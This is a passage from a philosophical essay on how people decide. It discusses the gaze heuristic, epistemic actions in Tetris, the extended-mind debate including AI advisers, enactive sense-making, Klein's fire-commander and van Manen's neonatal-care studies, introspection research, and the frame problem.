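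They also describe problem-solving as a loop of trying something and responding to the result. They use Simon's example of an architect who starts with a client's general wishes. Each drawing suggests new possibilities and requirements, and the goals change as the work goes on. Experiments on single choices between lotteries leave out this loop, because participants cannot alter the problem or learn from earlier attempts.

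This account works best where attempts take little effort and can be undone, as when an architect sketches a design and throws it away. The violinist cannot try out the operation, so she has to rely on the surgeon's record of other people's operations, and prediction matters more to her than to the architect.

Theorists also disagree about how far the body's role changes Simon's account of bounded rationality. In *Embodying Bounded Rationality*, Petracca (2021) orders embodied views by how far they depart from Simon's concept. Moderate views can inform his idea of a limited reasoner, while radical ones change what it means to be rational.

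### Ecological rationality and the gaze heuristic

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed the idea behind the scissors into a theory of ecological rationality. On this theory, a rule of thumb, or heuristic, is rational when it fits the surroundings in which someone uses it, even if it ignores most of the available information. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. All of the German students correctly chose San Diego, compared with 62% of the American students. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, so they picked the name they knew. This heuristic works because people hear more about large cities than small ones. It would fail if fame and size were unrelated.

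Gigerenzer's best-known example of a heuristic that uses the body is the gaze heuristic, a rule for catching something in flight. One way to catch a frisbee would be to estimate its speed, direction and spin, allow for the wind, calculate where it will land and run there. The gaze heuristic needs none of this:

1. Look at the frisbee and keep looking at it.
2. Start running.
3. Adjust your speed so that the angle of your gaze above the horizontal stays the same.

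If the angle grows, the frisbee is going to pass overhead, so the catcher should back away. If it shrinks, the frisbee will fall short, so she should run forward. The geometry explains why this works. Let h be the frisbee's height above her eyes, d its horizontal distance from her, and α the angle of her gaze. Then

d = h / tan α

While α stays constant, d shrinks in proportion to h. When the frisbee comes down to her eye level, h is zero, so d is also zero and the frisbee has reached her.

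Suppose the frisbee starts 6 metres above her eyes and 12 metres away horizontally. It sinks at 2 metres a second and flies towards her at 5 metres a second. The distance d is twice the height h, so her gaze starts at about 27 degrees, and she moves to keep it at that angle.

| Time | Height above her eyes | Frisbee's position | Distance she keeps | Her position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 6 m | 0 m | 12 m | 12 m |
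| 1 second | 4 m | 5 m | 8 m | 13 m |
| 2 seconds | 2 m | 10 m | 4 m | 14 m |
| 3 seconds | 0 m | 15 m | 0 m | 15 m |

She backs away at a metre a second and reaches 15 metres at the same time as the frisbee, without ever having worked out that it would land there. If a gust of wind slows the frisbee, the angle of her gaze begins to fall and she runs forward.

The simple rule works only for an object that is already falling. While a ball is still rising, a fielder has to let the angle grow in a controlled way. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996) filmed fielders and found that they ran at speeds that kept the tangent of the angle rising at a steady rate. They were usually still moving when they caught the ball. If they had calculated the landing point, they could have run there and waited.

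The heuristic shows that good action doesn't always require a prediction. The catcher still needs data, but only on one quantity, which she keeps up to date by moving. However, the heuristic doesn't show that she does anything a machine couldn't. Engineers have used the same principle in rocket technology, as Gallagher and colleagues mention, and the three steps could be written as a short computer program.

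Two contributors to their collection, Teppo Felin and Jan Koenderink, object that research on ecological rationality still treats people as "intuitive statisticians" who weigh cues. They prefer to think of people as "probing organisms" and emphasize what people find salient and relevant. Their objection applies to the city question, because the experimenters chose both the question and the answers. The gaze heuristic has a similar limit, since it starts after someone has decided that the frisbee is worth catching.

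### Rearranging the world in order to think

The catcher moves to get the frisbee, but David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that people also move things just to make thinking easier. In "On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action" (1994), they studied people playing Tetris, a computer game in which shapes made of four squares fall down the screen. The player turns each piece and shifts it sideways to fit the gaps at the bottom.

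Tetris players made many more turns than they needed to put each piece in place. They often began turning a piece very early, sometimes before all of it had appeared on the screen. They would not have made these extra turns if they had first worked out where the piece should go and then put it there. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions because they give the player information, whereas pragmatic actions bring her physically closer to her goal.

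This is worth doing because it saves time while the piece is falling. According to the figures Clark and Chalmers took from this research, turning a piece through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 on the screen, including about 200 to select the button. A player has to turn an L-shaped piece three times to see it in all four positions, which takes about 3 seconds in the head and about 0.9 seconds on the screen.

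Maglio and Kirsh reported in 1996 that players made more of these extra moves as they improved, but Marc Destefano, John Lindstedt and Wayne Gray found in 2011 that experts made fewer. Some extra turns may therefore compensate for a player's inability, so far, to recognise a good fit at a glance.

According to the embedded thesis, the player turns the piece on the screen to help her think, while according to the extended thesis, the turning is part of her thinking. Both theses are compatible with the same timings and number of extra turns, so the case for the extended thesis has to come from philosophical argument.

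### The parity principle and Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers made that argument by imagining three Tetris players. One turns the pieces in her head, another presses a button to turn them on the screen, and a third has a brain implant that turns them as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the third player's thinking. But the button does the same job, and the main difference is that it is outside the player's head. Clark and Chalmers's parity principle therefore holds that if a process would count as cognitive when it happened in the head, it also counts when part of it happens outside.

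Clark and Chalmers then applied the principle to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the note guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

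Not everything a person can look up meets this standard. Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's notebook, and philosophers often call the requirements of reliable access and trust the "trust and glue" conditions. An AI adviser meets only some of them. Suppose the violinist uses one every day, telling it how long she practised, where her hand hurt and how she feels about surgery, and asking for its advice.

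| Condition | Otto's notebook | The violinist's AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| It is nearly always there when needed | Yes | Usually, but the company can change or withdraw it |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Yes |
| The user accepts the information automatically | Yes | Perhaps, but she has good reason not to |
| The user endorsed the information in the past | Yes, he wrote it down | Only what she told it herself |

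Clark and Chalmers had doubts about the fourth condition, since people can pick up beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them. The condition is still useful here because it separates two things the adviser does. The adviser works much like Otto's notebook when it reminds her that her ring finger hurt after twenty minutes on 3 March, but when it recommends surgery, it produces something she has never seen before.

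The record could even include her values. Suppose she told the adviser in spring that living with the pain was worth 0.95 to her, and in autumn she relies on that figure as her own settled view. By the parity principle, this valuation, which no surgical study contains, would then be part of her mind even though it is stored on a company's server.

The third condition is the hardest for language models to meet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas people should check what a language model produces. They cite research from 2024 in which models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% whether or not their answers were right. A person who uses a model well therefore fails the condition, and the paper concludes that such a model is "consulted, not extended".

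Oddly, a careless user who accepts every answer would then have an extended mind, while a careful user would not. People also double-check their own memories and distrust some of their feelings, yet these remain part of their minds. Automatic acceptance therefore looks like a poor test for anything that takes part in deliberation. Margondai and colleagues themselves prefer the concept of an "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold (2019), which does not require automatic acceptance. The concept also takes into account that an AI system adapts to its user, unlike a notebook, and could be used to manipulate her.

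### The coupling objection

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the argument at an earlier step. They accept that Otto and his notebook are coupled, meaning that each affects the other, but they deny that this makes the notebook part of his mind. In an ordinary thermostat, a metal strip expands as the room warms up. The strip and the air are closely coupled, but the strip's expansion does not extend into the air. Adams and Aizawa mock the opposite reasoning with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call the step from "coupled to a mind" to "part of a mind" the coupling-constitution fallacy.

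They also propose a "mark of the cognitive", a test for which processes count as thinking. The test requires cognitive states to have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agree on how to read them. It also depends on how the processes work. For example, people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but a notebook shows no such pattern.

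Clark replied that nobody claims the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. On his view, coupling matters because it lets the notebook play a certain role in guiding Otto, and that role makes it part of Otto's mind. This answers the joke, but whether the notebook qualifies then depends on how one describes the role. It qualifies if the role requires only stored information that guides action, but not if the role includes the quirks of human memory.

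A good reason to prefer the looser description is that a Martian whose memory worked quite differently from ours could still remember things. But Mark Sprevak (2009) argued that anyone who accepts this has to accept far more cases of extended minds than Clark would want, perhaps including a mind that contains books its owner has never read.

Other defenders of the extended mind no longer require a tool to do what a brain does. *From computers to cultivation* contrasts the parity principle with the complementarity principle, on which outside resources can count as part of the mind because they add something the brain lacks. With pencil and paper, for instance, people can multiply very large numbers. Complementarity suits language models better than parity does, since a model can search thousands of documents in a way that no brain can. But it also gives up the comparison with processes in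 the head, which originally explained why a tool should count. Its defenders usually appeal to how closely person and tool work together, which is a matter of degree.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is Robert Rupert's (2004) argument that the embedded thesis explains the same findings without redrawing the mind's boundaries. Psychologists also need to study a person who stays the same while she moves from one tool to another. Suppose the violinist used a list on Monday, a splint on Tuesday and an AI adviser on Wednesday. If each was part of her mind only while she used it, it would be harder to say whose opinion about the surgery had changed over the week.

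Because none of these arguments has settled the dispute, the extended thesis is a weaker basis for claims about AI than the embedded thesis, which the Tetris study and the gaze heuristic support.

### Language models as parts of human thinking

Clark expects AI to make the extended view seem ordinary. In an interview that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, he says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is properly integrated with what they know, and that people will extend their minds with more personalised AI. His article "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025) argues that humans have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that they now need to become better at judging what to trust.

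In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They built a system called Digital Andy from an OpenAI model and 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app searches a database of these texts for the passages closest in meaning and sends them to the model with the question. The database seems to do for the model what the notebook does for Otto.

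Smart and colleagues found two problems with the comparison. The first is that the model had evidently learned about Clark's work in training, so it could often answer without the database. They don't think this matters much, because a notebook would still guide Inga if she chose to look up the museum in it when she could have remembered it. The second is that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app fetches the passages before the model does anything. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although they disagree about how much the second problem matters. Models that start their own searches come closer to being extended systems.

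The same reasoning applies, uncomfortably, to people. A manager who opens an AI adviser and asks it a question is in Otto's position. But suppose her company's software collects the documents, drafts a decision and then prompts her to approve it. The software starts and finishes the process and she supplies one step, so she looks more like the notebook than like Otto. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* discusses human-extended machine cognition, in which a machine is at the centre and people are the extension. This discussion challenges Clark's long-held view that "cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", meaning that a living creature remains the core of any extended system.

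In *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) think generative AI differs from older examples such as notebooks, which are passive. They compare thinking with tools to making a pot, where the shape emerges as the potter's hands meet the clay. They liken generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself in anticipation of the potter's movements. They coin "midtended", between "intended" and "extended", for cases where a system's contributions become part of what a person is intentionally making and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

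Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class an exchange of complete messages with a chatbot as conversation rather than midtended cognition, which happens at a finer scale, word by word or stroke by stroke. For example, the violinist might type "After a lot of thought, I would prefer to" in a message to her surgeon, accept the software's suggestion of "go ahead", and feel that the words are her own. They may express what she already wanted, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that people may also adopt suggestions out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is not good enough. Her feeling that the words are her own therefore doesn't show that the choice came from her own values.

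They also argue that the less a person notices a hammer or a cane while using it, the more fully it seems to serve her intentions. A smart tennis racket that corrects her stroke also feels natural to use, but it changes what she does without her noticing. An AI adviser that never interrupts her train of thought may do the same.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, goes further and treats language models as helping to constitute human thought and action. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) similarly treats the person and the model together as the unit that reasons, because fluent answers can shape how a person interprets a problem and remove her doubts too early. It accepts that the model has no body or goals of its own. This effect on the person is a good reason to study the two together, but it does not establish that they form one thinker, since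 a persuasive friend can have the same effect and most people would call that influence.

Noller also reports several criticisms of the extended view's optimism. Jesper Aagaard criticizes a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people's tools serve the same ends as the people themselves. Jan Slaby calls it "mind invasion" when technologies shape people's feelings and habits from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen adds that companies design many digital systems to serve their own interests. For instance, a company that earns more the longer people play might design its practice app to downplay the violinist's pain. If the app is part of her mind, so is the company's interest in keeping her playing. The embedded theorist can say more simply that the company is influencing her.

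### Where the extended and enactive views part

The extended view makes it hard to separate human judgement cleanly from machine analysis. Petracca describes Clark's position as extended functionalism, which holds that a resource is cognitive because of what it does, not where it is. Clark also keeps computation and representation in his account. If the violinist's adviser adds up her practice hours and she weighs the total against her fear of surgery, both steps may be part of a single decision process. One can still distinguish adding up from weighing, but that distinction would not automatically assign one step to the machine and the other to the person.

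If part of a person's reasoning takes place on paper or in a computer, then people do not decide solely by computing over *inner* representations. This supports the claim about how people decide, but only by moving some of the computation outside the head. It does not support the claim that no computing system can decide. Someone who counts a process as thinking because of its function has no obvious reason to exclude a machine that performs the whole function by itself.

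Enactivists tend to separate the living agent from the tools it uses. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, who work in this tradition, say that talking to a language model may resemble talking to a person more than using a notebook. But they hesitate to treat the model as a social partner because they hold that such systems are not autonomous agents. They call human activity purposeful and a model's output only "purpose-structured", because people's purposes shaped the text the model learned from. They compare a model to an AI system that designs a city's road signs. The signs may slow traffic near schools, but neither the signs nor the system has any concern for the children.

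Enactive ideas do not always lead to such a sharp division. Noller also draws on them, yet he describes language models as "linguistic enactors" that take part in human sense-making through dialogue. *Integrating 4E cognition with science and technology studies* (2025) takes an intermediate position, treating an AI system's output as a set of affordances that a user takes up using her know-how and practical understanding. If a violinist and a clerk received the same page of advice about a hand operation, the violinist might stop at a remark about reduced finger control while the clerk reads on.

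## Deciding as making sense of a situation

When the violinist stops at that remark, she is doing what enactivists call sense-making, in which an agent gives its situation significance in light of its own needs and concerns. The clerk reads the same words, but they have less to do with his life. Writers who apply this idea to decisions argue that a person must first make sense of a situation as one that calls for a choice, and that research on decisions usually starts after she has done so.

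### The five ideas of the enactive approach

Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, complain that people sometimes use "enactive" to mean just "active". They tie the word to five connected ideas: autonomy, sense-making, emergence, embodiment and experience.

Di Paolo and colleagues call a system autonomous if it produces and maintains itself. In a living cell, the membrane holds together the chemicals that react inside it, and those reactions renew the membrane. Each process depends on others in the same system, which they call operational closure. The cell still needs matter and energy from outside, and it is precarious, meaning that it falls apart if it stops maintaining itself. A machine that cannot rebuild itself follows the design that someone gave it, however flexible its behaviour.

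The cell is also their clearest example of emergence. Only the whole network of molecules maintains itself in this way, and the network in turn affects what its molecules do. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore distrust explanations that attribute something the whole organism does to one of its parts, such as a brain module that judges what is valuable. They compare this to locating a car's speed in the accelerator pedal.

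An experiment by Charles Lenay and colleagues illustrates embodiment. Blindfolded participants wore a light sensor on one finger and felt a single on-or-off signal on the skin whenever light reached the sensor. They could find only the general direction of a lamp when the wrist was held still, but they could learn to perceive its distance too when the wrist was free. The signal was just as simple in both cases, so the improvement came from how they moved.

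The idea of experience is partly a rule that researchers should study what a person lives through as carefully as her behaviour or her brain, and let these studies inform one another. Training as a wine taster, for instance, teaches a person facts about wine and also changes how it tastes to her.

Sense-making follows from autonomy. A cell has to keep itself going, so the things it meets can help or harm it. Di Paolo and colleagues define the value of a situation as how much it affects whether such a self-maintaining process can continue.

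A standard example is a bacterium in water where sugar is more concentrated in one direction. *E. coli* swims roughly straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It cannot steer towards the sugar, but it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago and delays its next tumble if the level is rising. If it swims at 25 micrometres a second, and its runs average 1.4 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it, one average run each way takes it 35 micrometres forward and 25 back, so it gains 10 micrometres without working out where the sugar is.

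On the enactive account, sugar is food for the bacterium only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. The molecule has the same structure whether or not anything nearby can eat it. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a mutation in some internal mechanism for judging food could not make poison good for an organism. The mutant might seek out poison, but it would still die. For poison to be good for it, the whole organism would have to work differently, as when a patient's body adapts to rising doses of a drug until he would die without it.

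Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the bacterium *E. coli* swims towards a chemical relative of the sugar galactose that its receptors detect but that it cannot use as food. An enactivist can call this a mistake, because the bacterium's own survival sets the standard for success. But a programmer could write the rule that guides its swimming in a few lines of code. The example helps to explain why things can be good or bad for a living being, but it does not show that a living being's behaviour is beyond computation.

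### Whether alternatives exist without a decider

Strle, in *Embodied, Enacted and Experienced Decision-Making* (2016), applies sense-making to human choices. He counts something as a decision only if the decider is at least partly aware of it, so on his view the bacterium makes sense of its surroundings without deciding. He also objects to standard definitions of a decision, which start from a set of options. He argues that options depend on the person deciding and exist for her only if she takes the situation to call for a choice.

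He imagines several people choosing an ice cream. One looks at the flavours, remembers how they tasted and picks one. Another worries about her diet and finds out which shops sell the healthiest kind. A third always has chocolate, so he has nothing to decide. Similarly, one student leaving school agonises over what to study, while another has known for years and enrols. An observer who recorded the available courses and each student's final choice would count two decisions, although only the first student made one.

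This difference is hard to see in laboratory tasks because the researchers supply the options. In the moving-dots task the participant may answer only "left" or "right", and in the Iowa Gambling Task she must draw from one of four decks. Strle's other example is a study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006), in which people chose between four cars after reading either four or twelve facts about each. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. The researchers decided beforehand which features were positive and defined the best car as the one with the most of them. They did not find out whether participants cared about those features, or whether they found the longer list more complicated.

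Strle also argues that most embodied accounts of decision-making repeat the error. Lepora and Pezzulo write that the body's movements influence "our central cognition". Strle takes this to mean that a central decider remains and the body only affects it from outside. He thinks Damasio similarly keeps emotion separate from higher thought. He also says that none of these accounts considers the body as a person experiences it.

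The first criticism applies more to Lepora and Pezzulo's wording than to their embodied choice model, which makes the reach part of the decision. The criticism about experience is fairer, because researchers who study reaching measure the hand's path to the millimetre but rarely ask participants what they thought they were doing. Strle turns to two studies from outside the laboratory for evidence about how people understand their own decisions.

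### Fire commanders who saw one course of action

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the United States Army, asked how experienced people decide under extreme time pressure. They interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer first described a demanding incident without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline, asking what he had seen, known and wanted at each point where he could have acted differently. They identified 156 of these decision points in 32 incidents.

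Klein and colleagues expected commanders to compare only two options at a time, which they considered a radical idea because the standard models assumed many more. But even two was an overestimate. The table gives the oil pumping station fire its own column because the officers there had never dealt with anything like it.

| How the commander arrived at an action | Pumping station | All other incidents | Total |
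|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and did what such situations call for | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 (12%) |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |

Most of the fire commanders did not think they had been making decisions. To confirm that a decision point existed, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes had to suggest the options themselves. Strle concludes that the commanders made no choices. He argues that a psychologist who gave them a written list of actions and told them to pick the best would have recorded a comparison of alternatives that never happens at a fire.

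One of the rescues shows how a commander can consider a single option at a time. A woman had jumped from a road bridge and was hanging, barely conscious, across the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out to hold her arms and legs. The commander first thought of a rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was lying face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same drawback, and he tried but failed to find another way to use it. Finally he remembered the belts that firefighters wear on ladders, which fasten easily from behind, and sent for one. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared one piece of equipment with another.

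The belt was too big for her. She slipped through it and fell, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

It seems too strong to say that this man made no choices, since he considered and rejected the harness and the strap. But he did not compare the options and choose the best, as the expected-utility rule requires. His method is closer to Simon's satisficing, and Klein and colleagues say their findings are consistent with it.

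The officers' familiarity with fires and the speed at which they had to act probably explain much of the result. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute. At the pumping station, where the fire burned for a week, they compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, but elsewhere they did so at 10 of 134. One officer at the pumping station recalled that "our heads were like stone", and they made progress only after bringing in consultants who had fought such fires before. The violinist, who has weeks to think and has never had hand surgery, is more like the officers at the pumping station.

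The method has weaknesses too. Thirteen of the incidents had happened more than a year before the interview, and the researchers often had to infer how an officer had decided. They did not formally test whether two coders would classify the same decision in the same way. They also set out to learn how commanders decide, not how good their decisions are. Experts can trust this kind of recognition only in some fields and under some conditions.

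### Parents in neonatal intensive care

The second study Strle discusses concerns slower decisions with more at stake. For his doctoral thesis, *Phenomena of Neonatology* (2013), the physician Michael van Manen interviewed 14 parents whose babies were in intensive care. He wanted to know what it is like to face a decision about whether to begin, limit or stop treatment, and he describes five ways parents experienced such decisions. He published this work as an article in 2014.

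Some parents did not see a decision to make. Doctors repeatedly asked the parents of a boy called Sam about taking him off life support. To the parents this meant killing him, and they began to avoid the staff, and even stopped visiting their son at times, so that nobody could raise it. Other parents looked for a way out of the decision. Others imagined the consequences, like the couple who pictured their son living at home, down to the colours and bedding in his room, until they knew that they could cope. One father remained undecided because he could not do right by both his disabled son and his other children. Some parents kept reconsidering a decision they had already made, over breakfast or while brushing their teeth. Others found that they were no longer undecided. One mother had been struggling to choose between palliative care and a heart transplant for her daughter, and was listening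 to the doctors explain the risks again when she suddenly felt that the decision was made.

One couple had a baby daughter on a ventilator. The doctors said they could leave her on it, where she would slowly get worse, give her dexamethasone, a drug that might help her lungs but harm her brain, or withdraw treatment. The parents ruled out the first option because they did not want her to suffer. They went for a walk and talked about what sort of life she might have and what they could live with. They felt there was no clear right answer and no time to find one, and they almost decided to withdraw treatment. The mother said later that perhaps they had been looking for an excuse to give her the drug. On the way back, her husband suggested asking for an ultrasound scan of the baby's head. They would withdraw treatment if it showed bleeding in the brain, and otherwise give her the drug.

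The scan could settle these parents' decision only because they had already agreed what each result would mean. Another couple might have gone ahead with treatment despite a bleed. A scan taken before treatment also could not show what the drug would do to their daughter's brain, which was what they feared. The case supports the missing-inputs claim well.

Van Manen edited the interviews into short accounts that bring out his themes, and he did not count how many parents had each kind of experience. The study therefore shows that parents can experience such decisions in these ways, but not how often they do.

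Both studies also make the strongest form of Strle's claim about alternatives hard to accept. The commander could have used a rope, although it did not occur to him, and his regret would make no sense if that option had not existed. Sam's doctors could have withdrawn treatment, whether or not his parents regarded it as a choice. Van Manen grants that, from a rational point of view, such a "nondecision" is also a decision. A more defensible version of Strle's claim is that an option plays no part in someone's deliberation until it makes sense to her as something she could do. Recognising an option in this way is part of framing.

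### Whether people can report how they decide

Strle's approach relies on people's accounts of their own decisions, and psychologists have good evidence that these accounts are often wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

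Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. When participants missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

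Strle replies that Nisbett and Wilson tested people's theories about themselves. A shopper asked why she chose the fourth pair will offer a plausible reason, but describing what she saw and felt as she chose is a different task that people can learn to do better. He cites Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), who repeated the photograph experiment but sometimes had a trained interviewer first help the participant recall, step by step, how she had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

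This improvement is impressive, but it doesn't fully support Strle's argument. A person who spends several minutes recalling a face will remember it better and so be more likely to notice a swap, but she may still be wrong about what attracted her to it.

Klein and colleagues planned their interviews with Nisbett and Wilson's paper in mind. They asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a particular moment, rather than simply why they had done something. They also pressed first for signs that officers had compared options or made calculations, so an officer who wanted to please them would have reported more options. It is also easier for people to know that nothing else occurred to them than to know that the position of the stockings did not affect them. The two field studies are therefore fairly good evidence of which options people had in mind, but weaker evidence of what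 caused their actions.

### From bacteria to deliberation

An enactive account of deciding also faces the scaling-up problem, which Di Paolo and colleagues themselves describe. Responding to one's surroundings may be enough to explain how an insect finds its way, but not how someone plans a trip from Brighton to La Rochelle, revises for a mathematics exam or designs a house. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry" because they require a person to deal with things that are absent, merely possible or abstract. The violinist's decision is one of these problems, since she has to think about a hand she does not yet have.

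In another example from the field studies, a fire commander had to free an unconscious driver from a crashed car. The standard procedure was to prise the metal apart, but he noticed that the roof supports had snapped and wondered whether his crew could lift the man out from above. He imagined the rescue at least twice, down to the angle at which they would turn the driver, before giving the order. The parents who imagined furnishing a bedroom were doing something similar over years instead of minutes. The easiest explanation is that all of them used inner representations of something that had not happened.

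Di Paolo and colleagues reply that if enactivism cannot yet explain something, it does not follow that an updated version of the older theory must be right. They also sketch how simple sense-making could develop into deliberation through play. A child who feeds a doll from an empty spoon gives the spoon a meaning it lacks in her actual surroundings, and they suggest that people learn to handle meanings through activities like this. Language and social norms then allow a person to set aims for her own body that have little to do with staying alive, such as dieting or enduring the pain of a yoga class.

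They call these ideas speculative, which seems right. Children may well learn to think about what is absent through play, but this does not explain how they do it without representations. The reply works better for an enactivist who allows representations at this level.

The concept of sense-making may also change too much as it is extended from bacteria to people. In *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, Kartasheva observes that enactivists now apply it at five levels: biological, sensorimotor, participatory (where agents make sense of something together), linguistic and existential. The theory has fragmented as a result. In her preliminary analysis, the principles taken from biology change in kind from one level to the next, rather than just becoming more complex. If so, the bacterium is a poor guide to the violinist, because "what matters to her" would no longer mean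 "what keeps her alive", and she might reasonably risk her health for her music.

Kartasheva tentatively places people's interactions with AI at the sensorimotor level, where perception and action guide each other, and says they fall short of participatory sense-making in the strong sense. The sensorimotor level is a surprising place for conversations with a chatbot, which consist almost entirely of language. Presumably she doesn't place them at the participatory level because the AI system lacks the autonomy of a living thing, which is how she distinguishes it from its human partner.

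### Recognition as learned pattern-matching

Strle uses the fire commanders as evidence against the traditional view of the mind, but Klein and colleagues, who interviewed them, drew a different conclusion. They reported "a matching process, rather than a calculational process". In their recognition-primed decision model, a commander matches the scene to a prototype, a typical case built up in memory from many similar fires. The prototype includes expectations and a usual response. If the match is good, he acts at once. If something is unusual, he imagines carrying out the response, then uses it, adapts it or moves on to the next response.

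A fire officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement beneath them. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest that he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which usually follow a familiar pattern.

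Herbert Simon wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and he thought a computer could recognize things too. Machine learning is routinely used to detect unusual combinations of readings. If that is all the officer did, the study does not support the human-process claim. It may even count against the machine-limit claim, that no computing system can decide, because the part of the commander's skill that looked least like calculation would be something machines do well.

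An enactivist can answer that the commanders learned their patterns by acting. At a factory fire, for example, an officer had to judge whether a roof felt spongy, which would mean fire was burning beneath it. Inexperienced firefighters think every roof feels spongy, and they learn the difference only by walking on many roofs. The enactivist is right about how firefighters acquire the skill, but this does not rule out a machine that learns the same distinction from pressure sensors or from a robot's own footsteps.

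A better answer concerns what counts as a pattern. Di Paolo and colleagues deny that organisms extract meanings already present in their surroundings, and one of the fires illustrates their point. A commander arrived at an apartment building, found flames in the laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor. The front staircase did not particularly matter to him then. When he saw smoke coming from under the roof, he realised that the fire had reached the top floor. His aim changed from putting out the fire to getting people out, and the staircase, though itself unchanged, became one of the most important things in the building.

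A defender of pattern-matching will say that the commander's current aim is one more input. Klein and colleagues include goals in their model for this reason, and engineers can build systems that look for different things when their goals change. To answer this objection, the enactivist must also argue either that no procedure could pick out what matters from everything that might matter in a burning building, or that things can matter only to a system that has something to lose.

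## The argument that relevance cannot be computed

The staircase in the burning apartment building became important when the commander's aim changed. Several philosophers and biologists argue that no procedure could have picked it out from everything else in the building. Their argument grew out of a difficulty AI researchers had in the 1960s when they tried to describe simple actions in logic.

### The frame problem

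John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who worked on logic-based AI, named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to write formulas for what an action changes without also writing out everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules:

- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

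Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. Anybody would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But if a program's only rules are that painting an object gives it the new colour and moving it puts it in the new place, the program can infer only that the object is in the garden, because the rules leave open whether moving it changed its colour. A programmer can add rules that moving does not change colours and painting does not change positions, which logicians call frame axioms. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000.

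A better approach would be to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this assumption, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. The conclusion that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, for example, has to be withdrawn if the object is moved into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow such cancellations, and according to the Encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

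Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how anyone manages to act on what is relevant without first considering everything that is not. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates it with three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out, but has not worked out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come with it. The second robot is built to deduce the side effects of its plans, and its bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes.

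Faster retrieval does not solve this problem. A search engine can find, in a fraction of a second, every page that mentions bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to realise that both matter to the question.

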